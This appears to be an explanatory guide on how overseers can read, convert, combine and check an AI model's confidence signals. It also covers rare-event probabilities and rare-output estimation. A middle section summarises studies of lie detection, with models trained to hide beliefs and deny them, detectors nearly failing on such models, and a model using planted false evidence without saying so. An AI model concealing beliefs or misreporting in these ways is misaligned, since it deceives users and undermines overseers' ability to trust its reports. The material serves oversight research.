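Matching percentiles puts the three readings on one scale. If a stated confidence of 0.95 is higher than 80% of the model's stated confidences on a set of claims, it corresponds to the token probability that is higher than 80% of the model's token probabilities on the same claims. Converting back returns the original number, except where many claims share one stated value. The readings can still differ on individual claims after matching.

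An overseer can also use the outcome maps to match readings from two channels. A stated 0.95 has converted log-odds of 0.87. The token probability with the same converted value has raw log-odds of (0.87 + 0.7)/1.2 = 1.31, or a probability of 0.79. A stated 0.95 and a token probability of 0.79 are equally good signs that a claim is true, but they need not express the same credence, because one channel may contain less information about the truth.

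Mapping one channel onto another doesn't show which channel's scale matches the model's credence. Percentile matching might show that a stated 0.95 corresponds to a token probability of 0.85, but not whether the credence is 0.95, 0.85 or something else. The latent belief fitted to 16 outputs has the same limitation, because its scale comes from the stated probability. The overseer has to choose a reference channel and name it with every converted number they report.

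More powerful maps to outcomes move further from the model's own credence. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model with 1 billion parameters to correct stated forecasts. It takes the question as input along with the forecast, so it can convert 0.80 to 0.90 for one question and to 0.60 for another. They trained it on the outcomes of 7,824 resolved questions and on people's forecasts for them. On 1,614 later questions, its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from the standard maps. But its output includes information from the second model and the human forecasters, so it is an improved forecast of the event rather than a reading of what the first model believes.

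An overseer who needs both kinds of information can record two numbers for each claim. In the example above, the overseer would record a 71% chance that the claim is true, based on labelled outcomes, and a credence of 0.95 on the scale of stated confidence.

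## What should an overseer conclude when the converted readings disagree?

Suppose an overseer converts three readings of one claim and gets 0.85 from stated confidence, 0.70 from token probability and 0.45 from a probe. Such disagreement is common. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared raw stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models. Across individual questions in eight classification tasks, the average correlation was only 0.135. Conversion can remove differences in scale, but it can't make two methods rank claims in the same order.

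### Is the disagreement real?

The readings must concern the same claim at the same point in the text. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's confidence before it reasons from its confidence afterwards. The first is an estimate of its chance of solving the problem, and the second is an estimate of the chance that the answer it wrote is correct. If a model solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 0.4. The right confidence afterwards might be 0.9 if it found and checked a solution, or 0.1 if the attempt was muddled.

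The model's confidence before reasoning should equal its confidence after reasoning, averaged over many attempts. An overseer can check this without knowing the answer to the problem. If the model's confidence is 0.4 before reasoning but averages 0.7 afterwards, at least one of the two is miscalibrated.

Next, the overseer compares the readings in log-odds. The stated 0.85 becomes 1.73 and the probe's 0.45 becomes −0.20, a gap of about 1.9. To put an error bar on the gap, the overseer refits both maps on about a thousand random resamples of the labelled claims and recomputes the gap each time. If 95% of the gaps lie between 0.8 and 3.0, a range that excludes zero, uncertainty in the maps is unlikely to explain the disagreement. When the data contain several answers to each question, the overseer should resample whole questions, not individual answers, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't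 Say* does. This error bar leaves out variation between runs, so the overseer should also take each reading several times.

Two converted readings can differ clearly and both be correct, because they describe different groups of claims. A reading of 0.85 from stated confidence means that 85% of claims with that stated confidence are true, and a reading of 0.45 from the probe means that 45% of claims with that probe output are true. The overseer should therefore check how often labelled claims show a gap this large, and treat the disagreement as ordinary if, for example, one in six does.

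An overseer should make this comparison within one kind of task. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each reading separately for every combination of model and task, the correlation between stated confidence and probe output rose from 0.086 to 0.83. Most of the rise came from differences in difficulty between the combinations, so it is weak evidence that the readings agree on individual questions.

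A cut-off can also make disagreements look lopsided. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the difference between stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. But they counted a reading as high only if it was above 0.5, and recalibrated stated confidence never went above 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The models therefore seemed to hedge too much: of 831 questions, 90 had low stated confidence but high agreement, and only 9 had the reverse.

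Finally, the overseer repeats the readings under other wordings. Each wording needs its own map, since a new scoring context can change the order of answers as well as their scores. Some gaps persist when the wording changes. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability on the same questions, and a differently worded request for a percentage did not change the direction of the gap in any of the five models. Some wordings should put pressure on the model, because Zhang and colleagues found that cues such as criticism or approval raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to token probability.

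### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average many repeats | The gap moves towards zero |
| A bad map | Check each reading by itself on labelled claims of the same kind | One reading doesn't match the share of true claims |
| Different targets | Collect cases where the two targets conflict | Each reading follows its own target |
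| Reasoning changed the belief | Take all readings at several points in the reasoning | Readings at the same point agree, and they move together |
| A misleading report | Change the audience or the incentives, but not the evidence | Stated confidence changes and the other readings don't |

Averaging reduces only errors that vary between repeats. If the gap has a random error of 1 in log-odds, the average of ten repeats has an error of about 0.3. But in Dixon's tests of token probabilities, nearly all the error was the same every time.

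The overseer looks for a bad map by checking one channel at a time. If only 60% of claims about contracts with a converted stated confidence near 0.85 are true, that map is wrong for contracts, whatever the probe outputs. A new map isn't always enough. In Jayabahu's game, the probes that ranked the truth backwards had to be replaced by probes trained on different examples.

A probe meant to detect correct answers may instead track whether the model thinks its answer is right. The two usually agree, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected cases where they conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths and film questions, then judged their own answers. Lu kept only the confident judgements. A probe that tracks correctness should score right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Lu computed a direction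 from correct and incorrect answers in one subject, without using the models' judgements, and applied it to the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose correctness moves the activations up or down by α along one direction, and self-judgement moves them by β along a perpendicular one. If a researcher fits a direction to answers where the two coincide, then on the conflicting cases

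score of endorsed wrong answers − score of rejected right answers = 4β² − 4α²

The probe therefore agrees with the model's own judgement whenever β is larger than α. Lu's cases come from questions that the models answered inconsistently, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. But an overseer can run the same test on any correctness probe.

The model may also have changed its belief while reasoning between two readings. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods at each point in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: using a probe to predict the final answer, making the model answer immediately, and asking another model to infer the answer from the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the immediate answer often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed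 it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together. A change of belief is therefore a more plausible explanation for disagreement on hard problems than on recall questions.

A single-token probe that disagrees with the model halfway through its reasoning may just be too weak. Boppana and colleagues' probe pooled information from many tokens, whereas ordinary linear probes were near chance on the same task.

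Reasoning may change a model's forecasts little. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model stated similar confidence with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions.

The hardest explanation to establish for a disagreement is that the model's report is misleading. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared linear probes with token probabilities in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In most disagreements, at least one reading was uncertain. Only one of the three datasets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

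### Removing evidence and adding false evidence

An overseer can also change the evidence and see which readings change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports two such tests on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, whose prompts include news articles. The researchers first removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 comparisons. They then added a misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. In both tests, they measured how far each change moved the model's stated probability and the output of a correctness probe.

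Over all 1,792 cases, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the shift in stated probability. The probe and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time. For the removed articles, the researchers also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond its usual variation between runs. That change had a correlation of only 0.22 with the shift in stated probability. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the wording changed no more than usual. The probe still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of those 107.

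The model disclosed its use of false evidence more often. It followed the misleading article and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because 0.57 covers both tests and 0.22 covers only removals. If false articles moved both the probe and the forecast much more than removals did, pooling the tests would produce a correlation even if there were none within either test. A fair comparison would use the probe's correlation on the removals alone. Text similarity is also a crude measure of reasoning, since a model can reword a paragraph without changing its argument, or change the argument by editing one sentence.

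Chance may account for some of the 107 silent cases. The researchers averaged three runs for each prompt. If stated probabilities varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.065, about 35% of comparisons would show a shift above 0.05 even if the articles had no effect, which matches the share the researchers observed. If the probe was applied to the same runs, its readings could reflect these chance shifts too.

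### What the tests show about deception

The researchers trained their probe on whether answers were correct, not on lies, although they call it a lie detector. The tests suggest that a probe can detect the influence of evidence that the written reasoning leaves out, so an overseer shouldn't treat the reasoning as a complete list of what affected a forecast. But the tests don't show that the model believed one thing and reported another, or that it left out evidence to mislead anyone. When the reasoning didn't mention the evidence, the stated probability still moved, usually in the same direction as the probe's reading.

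*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and distinguishes it from a fixed response to a cue, such as an opossum playing dead. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. A prompt can also change what a model believes, and then its new answer is honest even if it contradicts an earlier one. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to vary the situation and see whether the model's statements depend on what its listener would come to believe. The overseer can also use the tests described earlier, which compare the model's stated beliefs with its actions.

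Lie detectors do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a belief and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held it. One model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on token probabilities. When they prompted the original models to lie, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

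A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. If a detector is right 65% of the time on both lies and honest answers, an alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. That would raise a 10% probability of a lie to only 17%.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

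In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), a probe and stated confidence disagreed because they had different targets. The study tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems of two to four steps, some with the result of an earlier step replaced by a wrong one. In all five model variants, linear probes separated corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91. Stated confidence did not reveal the errors. The models gave only two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. No measure based on token probabilities exceeded an AUROC of 0.70.

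But among the corrupted problems, the probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the error would spoil an otherwise correct final answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). When the researchers had the models recalculate the corrupted step, the share of problems that set off the probe fell from nearly all to about a third, without a matching gain in accuracy. If a probe like this flags an error despite high stated confidence, the overseer should recheck the earlier steps, but shouldn't treat the probe's output as the probability that the final answer is wrong.

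"Knowing" may also be too strong. In one model, a probe on the average of the token embeddings, the network's input before any layer has processed it, had an AUROC of about 0.91. Some of the signal may therefore come from the numbers in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar problem with probes that predicted whether sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset for factual recall, the probe at the first useful layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. An overseer should run the same comparison before treating a probe's disagreement as evidence about the model.

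### Combining the readings

An overseer who needs a single probability can combine the channels with a logistic regression on their log-odds:

combined log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three readings in log-odds. With only one reading, this is Platt scaling. The overseer fits the constant a and the weights b in the same way, using labelled claims that have all three readings. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), software for speaker recognition, combines systems this way. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses the same method to judge whether two texts have the same author.

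Suppose the fitted constant is −0.1 and the weights are 0.2 for stated confidence, 0.3 for token probability and 0.5 for the probe. The readings of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45 then give

−0.1 + 0.2 × 1.73 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = 0.40

which is a probability of 0.60.

Simply adding the converted log-odds can count the same evidence several times. Let ℓ be the log-odds of the base rate. Each converted reading already includes ℓ, so channel i contributes evidence of xᵢ − ℓ. These contributions add up if the channels are independent given the truth, which means that among true claims a high reading in one channel says nothing about the others, and likewise among false claims. Then

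combined log-odds = ℓ + (x₁ − ℓ) + (x₂ − ℓ) + (x₃ − ℓ) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2ℓ

At a base rate of 0.5, ℓ is 0. Three independent readings of 0.9 each have odds of 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 0.9986. If the three channels carry exactly the same information, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.9. At a base rate of 0.7, three independent readings of 0.9 give 0.993, because each reading already includes the base rate, which should be counted only once.

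Real channels usually lie between these extremes. Suppose the readings follow normal distributions with the same variance among true and among false claims, and any two of them have a correlation of r within each group. At even odds, the best combination of calibrated readings is

combined log-odds = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / (1 + 2r)

| Correlation r | Weight on each reading | Result of three readings of 0.9 |
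|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9986 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.964 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

At r = 0.5 the correct odds are 27 to 1, so adding the readings would overstate them by a factor of 27. The same logic applies to combining experts' forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains why a combined forecast can be more extreme than the average one when forecasters have different information. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), this shift away from the average should shrink as the experts share more information, and the combined forecast should sometimes be less extreme than the average.

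A language model's channels are unlikely to be independent, because they all depend on the same network. If the model has learned a popular myth, all three readings of it may be high. The overseer has to measure the correlation r separately among true claims and among false ones, because even channels with independent errors are correlated across all claims if they both track the truth. Logistic regression accounts for the overlap by fitting the weights of all the channels together.

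Strong overlap between the channels makes their individual weights unstable. A new sample of labelled claims might move much of the weight from stated confidence to token probability while barely changing the combined probability. A small penalty on the weights makes them more stable, but a channel with a low weight may still be informative on its own.

The gains from combining readings can be small. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of a probe's probabilities and the model's token probabilities. On science questions, GPT-J's accuracy was 84.1% with token probabilities, 88.6% with the probe and 90.5% with both. In the other five pairings of model and dataset, adding token probabilities improved on the probe by less than one percentage point or not at all.

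The regression can learn how to treat disagreements only from the labelled claims. If the readings for those claims include no misleading reports, a model that falsely states 99% confidence will still raise the combined probability. The overseer should therefore record the separate readings alongside the combined probability, and investigate unusually large gaps between the readings before relying on the combined probability.

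## Why are near-certain and rare-event beliefs so easy to misread?

Probabilities of 1% and 0.01% look almost the same on a chart, but an event at 1% is a hundred times as likely as one at 0.01%. In log-odds they are 4.6 apart, about as far as 50% is from 99%. Likewise, a claim with a 99% probability is a hundred times as likely to be wrong as one with a 99.99% probability. An overseer who worries about rare accidents needs to tell such probabilities apart. Token probabilities, linear probes and stated confidence all become unreliable near 0 and 1, and the errors barely affect the usual scores.

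### Floors and caps on stated numbers

A model that answers in whole percents can't state a probability between 0% and 1%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models translate words such as "improbable" into a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means that the event never happens. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses probabilities with two decimals by default and steps of 0.05 in a coarser version. Suppose a model's credence in an accident is 0.1%. With two decimals, it can write 0.01, which is ten times too high, or 0, which would mean the accident is impossible. With steps of 0.05, the lowest nonzero answer is fifty times too high.

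Forecasting software can cap a model's probabilities. Murphy's system raises any submitted probability below 0.02 to 0.02 and lowers any above 0.98 to 0.98. If the model runs out of time before submitting, the limits tighten to 0.05 and 0.95. A final forecast of 0.02 could therefore have been 0.019 or 0.000001 before the cap. An overseer who wants the model's credence should log the number before the software caps it.

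Caps exist for a good reason. Under the Brier score, submitting 0.02 does better than submitting 0 whenever such events happen more than 1% of the time. A cap can also allow for mistakes that the model doesn't notice. Suppose a model's readings of 0.999 are accurate, except that it misreads 1% of questions, and on those the claim is true half the time. The share of these claims that are true is then

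0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994

The odds are about 166 to 1 instead of 999 to 1. Even a reading of 0.999999 would justify a probability of at most 0.995 because of the misread questions.

### Does asking for "1 in N" help?

A model that can answer "1 in 10,000" can report probabilities below 1%, and the change of format greatly affects people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

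This doesn't show that the new format is more accurate. The examples changed along with the format and may have lowered the answers, and nobody knows the true probability. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a similar instability. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it, so asking may itself change the answer.

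There is less evidence on language models, and it doesn't favour finer scales. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared confidence in labelled bins with a direct number such as "0.95". Both reasoning and non-reasoning models were generally less well calibrated with the direct number. Dai and Wang got slightly better results from a 0 to 20 scale than from a 0 to 100 scale. Both studies measured performance over all questions, so they provide little evidence about beliefs below 1%.

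An overseer could test whether a model expresses small probabilities more accurately as percentages or as "1 in N" by asking about events whose probability anyone can calculate. For example, the chance of rolling five sixes with five dice is 1 in 7,776, or about 0.013%. The overseer would ask for many such probabilities in both formats, with the same examples in both prompts, and compare the errors in log-odds. Accurate answers would show that the model can express small probabilities, but its credence in a power-grid failure could still be wrong, because it can't calculate that probability from the rules of a game.

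### What a tiny token probability contains

Token probabilities have no rounding floor of this kind, since softmax gives every token some probability above zero. But a very small probability may contain little information about the claim. Suppose a model is sure that the answer to a question is "No" but still gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, because "Yes" is a common word in that position. It might give "Yes" the same 0.1% whether the claim's real chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

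Text contains a vast number of words and phrases that are individually rare but common in total. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model therefore has to spread some probability over many rare tokens. If it generates one, the text that follows can become incoherent. Larger models improve on this only slowly, because a bigger training set always brings new words and phrases that appear just once.

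To measure errors in the low-probability tail exactly, researchers can train neural networks on sentences from artificial languages, because they know each sentence's true probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) did this and found that the networks gave well-formed sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer. The networks also gave rare, ill-formed sentences too much probability, so raising all small probabilities would fix the first error but worsen the second.

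A newer comparison checks token probabilities against people's answers in a cloze test, where people fill in the missing word of a sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that words chosen by 75% of people got a token probability of only about 0.25. At the ends of the scale, 0.01 and 1, the average token probabilities were reasonably close to the human ones. But a small absolute difference can still be a large relative error for rare words. A token probability of 0.001 would be only 0.009 below a cloze probability of 0.01, yet it would be ten times too small. The human data also can't be used to check probabilities below 1 in 100.

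These studies measure the probability of strings, so the errors they report don't carry over directly to a yes/no reading. If an error halves the probability of both "Yes" and "No", renormalising removes it. But for a near-certain belief, one answer has nearly all the probability and the other is in the tail, so an error that affects only the tail appears in full in the log-odds.

### Maps and probes beyond their data

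A recalibration map can make a small probability much smaller. The fixed slope of √3 that Alur and colleagues used for Platt scaling turns a forecast of 2% into 0.12%, and 0.1% into about 1 in 157,000. But their scores improved mainly because of changes to mid-range forecasts, so the results are little evidence of how well the slope works at 2%.

Uncertainty about the slope also matters far more in the tail. With 200 labelled claims, a fitted slope could easily be off by 0.4.

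| Raw reading | Slope 1.33 | Slope 1.73 | Slope 2.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 2% | 0.56% | 0.12% | 0.025% |

The three slopes give nearly the same result for the 40% forecast, but for the 2% forecast the highest result is 22 times the lowest. The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight even at very low probabilities, which it won't if the model occasionally misreads a question.

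In a later test, the slope of √3 failed even as an overall correction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with retrieved news, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. It made the Brier score 1.7% worse and made related forecasts less consistent with each other. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes must happen and each has a forecast of one third, the slope lowers each forecast to 0.23, so they sum to 0.69 instead of 1.

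Linear probes extrapolate in the same way. A probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements can output 0.9999, which implies one error in 10,000 such claims. The training set is too small to measure that rate. The number comes from extending a straight line, whose slope depends partly on the penalty on the weights. Isotonic regression has the opposite problem of giving the same value to every reading beyond the last labelled one.

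### A model of judgement with hard limits

The bounded log-odds model, which psychologists developed to describe how people perceive probabilities, gives a compact description of these limits. As Tong and colleagues set it out, a person converts a probability to log-odds and then cuts off any value outside a fixed range:

λ = ln(p / (1 − p)), limited to the range from Δ₋ to Δ₊

The person then rescales this range to run from −Ψ to Ψ and mixes the result with an anchor, a fixed value towards which all judgements drift. The anchor's weight is largest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Finally, random noise is added and the result is converted back to a probability. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, the noise is independent from one judgement to the next and has the same size everywhere on the internal scale.

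Suppose the limits are −4 and 4 and Ψ is 3. Leaving out the noise and the anchor, small probabilities come out as follows:

| True probability | Log-odds | After the limit | After rescaling | Perceived probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.20 | −1.65 | 16% |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | −4 | −3 | 4.7% |

An overseer who knew the formula could convert 16% back to 10%, but no formula can convert 4.7% back, because 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% all produce that same reading. A steeper map can correct a channel that compresses log-odds, but it can't recover the information lost when a channel cuts them off. Murphy's cap cuts off log-odds at ±3.89, and rounding to whole percents has nearly the same effect. Repeated readings of the same claim show the noise.

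The resemblance is only descriptive, and the bounded model isn't the best account even of people. Tong and colleagues fitted several models to the judgements of 86 people who estimated what percentage of dots had a given colour. A Bayesian model with no preset shape for the internal scale fitted better than the bounded one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In the fitted model, people's internal scale was more precise near 0 and 1 than in the middle. A flat response to small probabilities therefore doesn't prove a hard limit, since a reader with noisy signals would also pull extreme values inward. For a language model, an overseer can check by comparing the average readings for events at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If they differ, a map can still separate them.

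### Why the usual scores miss the error

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a model reports c. The report's expected Brier score exceeds that of an honest report by (c − p)². For the log score, the expected excess is

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

in units called nats, which just means that the logarithm is natural. If the truth is 1% and the report is 0.01%, the Brier penalty is 0.0099², or about 0.0001. The log penalty is 0.01 × 4.605 − 0.99 × 0.00995 = 0.036.

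| True probability | Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The Brier score gives a hundredfold error about a rare event about the same penalty as a one-point error about a coin toss. ECE has the same weakness because it also measures gaps in probability. AUROC doesn't change at all if the readings stay in the same order. The log score is much more sensitive to these errors, and it penalises the underestimate more than the overestimate. But its penalty also shrinks as events become rarer. If the true probability is one in a million and the reported probability is one in a hundred million, the expected log penalty is only 0.0000036.

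Forecasts of quantities have a related problem. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast values such as a player's treasury in a simulated strategy game. Benchmarks often score only whether the value passes one threshold. Suppose two models both give a 95% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, but one's 90th percentile is 5,000 cases and the other's is 500,000. If there are 2,000 cases, both models get the same Brier score.

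The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) exposes the difference by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold. At the longest horizon in the game, more capable models had worse CRPS results (a rank correlation of −0.42 across 28 models), although they did better on the Brier score (+0.45 across 27 models). The worse results came mostly from the 90th percentile, which the more capable models set too high because they forecast that fast growth would continue. The pattern also appeared in data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but not influenza. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting an unbounded score alongside threshold scores. Their evidence concerns 10% tails, so it doesn't show how models handle events with a 0.1% probability, where mistakes would be even harder to see.

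### How many cases does a claim of 99.9% need?

Suppose an overseer checks n claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

r ≈ 3/n

Even if 100 claims contain no errors, the error rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the overseer needs about 3,000 claims with no errors. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 claims, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. To show that the error rate is below 0.01% (99.99% accuracy), the overseer needs ten times as many claims in each case.

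The channel must also have given each of these claims 99.9%. If only one claim in twenty gets a reading that high, the overseer has to collect about 60,000 claims to find 3,000. The labels must also be more accurate than the readings. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, 3,000 correct claims will seem to include about 15 errors, when an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 3.

Published samples are often far smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) tested 178 resolved Polymarket markets for the known tendency of betting markets to overprice unlikely outcomes. If the prices were calibrated, the 160 markets priced at 0.55 or below should have produced 60 positive outcomes, but they produced 50. The paper concludes that this result is consistent with the bias but that there is too little data to establish it. If all 160 markets had the same price, chance alone would typically move the total by about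 six in either direction. The prices in this test averaged 0.375, and a test of prices near 0.01 would need many more markets.

Lu's 12 forecasting models looked fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but a group that wide can hide large errors on the rarest events. Suppose it contains 50 forecasts of 0.01% and 50 of 6%, and three of the 100 events happen. The average forecast is about 3%, so the group looks perfectly calibrated. But if one of those three events had a forecast of 0.01%, then 2% of the events with that forecast happened, which is 200 times the predicted rate.

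### A decision with a threshold of 0.1%

Suppose an overseer can pay 1 unit to inspect a machine and prevent an accident that would cost 1,000. Inspection is worthwhile when 1,000 × p is greater than 1, so the threshold is 0.1%. The decision then depends heavily on how the overseer got the reading:

| Reading | Value | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in whole percents | 0% or 1% | Depends on the rounding |
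| Forecast capped at 2% | At least 2% | Always |
| Forecast of 2%, then a slope of 1.73 | 0.12% | Yes |
| Forecast of 2%, then a slope of 1.80 | 0.09% | No |

The decision flips at a slope of 1.77, only 0.04 above √3, and a few hundred claims are too few to estimate the slope that precisely.

The Brier score gives the same penalty to both errors in the earlier table, each off by a factor of 100, but they lead to different expected losses here. If the true probability is 1% and the overseer reads 0.01%, skipping the inspection saves 1 unit but adds an expected loss of 10, for a net loss of 9. If the true probability is 0.01% and the overseer reads 1%, the inspection uses 1 unit and prevents an expected loss of 0.1, for a net loss of 0.9.

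When a reading is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the probability is on, it is sensible to report a range and ask whether the decision would change within it. In this example, the range of 0.025% to 0.56% contains the 0.1% threshold. Inspecting is the better choice unless the overseer has other reasons to think the probability is near the low end, because wrongly skipping an inspection can be much worse than wrongly doing one. An overseer could also have the model choose whether to inspect, given the stated costs. However, Smolin and Wilder's decision experiments tested no threshold below 5%, so they don't show that models act coherently at 0.1%.

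### A rare event is different from a rare output

A model may have a credence of one in a million that a certain bridge will collapse this year, and also a one-in-a-million chance of writing that the bridge has already collapsed. The credence is about the bridge, whose risk engineers could assess without the model, while the chance of writing the false sentence is about the model's behavior and could be measured by sampling enough responses. Writing that sentence once in a million responses doesn't show that the model's credence in a collapse is one in a million, just as always predicting "heads" for a biased coin doesn't show that a model is certain the coin will land heads.

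Rare outputs still matter when a model handles many messages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day.

Direct sampling is a poor way to measure very small probabilities. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples, so the estimate is usually zero. If it appears once, the estimate is ten times too high. Liu and colleagues estimate that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples.

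Importance sampling reduces the number. The researcher draws samples x from a different distribution q, which produces the behaviour more often, and weights each one by its probability under the original distribution p divided by its probability under q:

estimate = average of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the behaviour occurs, 0 otherwise)

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of samples from q, each 100,000 times as likely under q as under p. Then 1,000 samples yield about 100 hits with a weight of 0.00001 each, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. If q rarely produces some of the ways in which the behaviour can happen, most runs give an estimate that is too low, and an occasional run includes one of these rare cases with a very large weight.

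### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem by estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random inputs. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on more than four billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

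Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the target token more likely, while activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any. One version of activation extrapolation splits each of n activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in every possible way, which produces n² artificial activations. Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best.

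Work from 2026 mostly keeps the prompt fixed and studies the randomness in the model's responses, which is closer to the bridge example. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, regenerates the rest and favours versions with more extreme readability scores. It then corrects for this preference and gives confidence intervals.

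Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the model's weights until the behaviour becomes common, then use the changed model as q. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities down to one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting easiest to verify, estimating the probabilities of events rarer than one in ten million took, on average, over 800 times less computation than direct sampling. When they tested Dorman and colleagues' method for comparison, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

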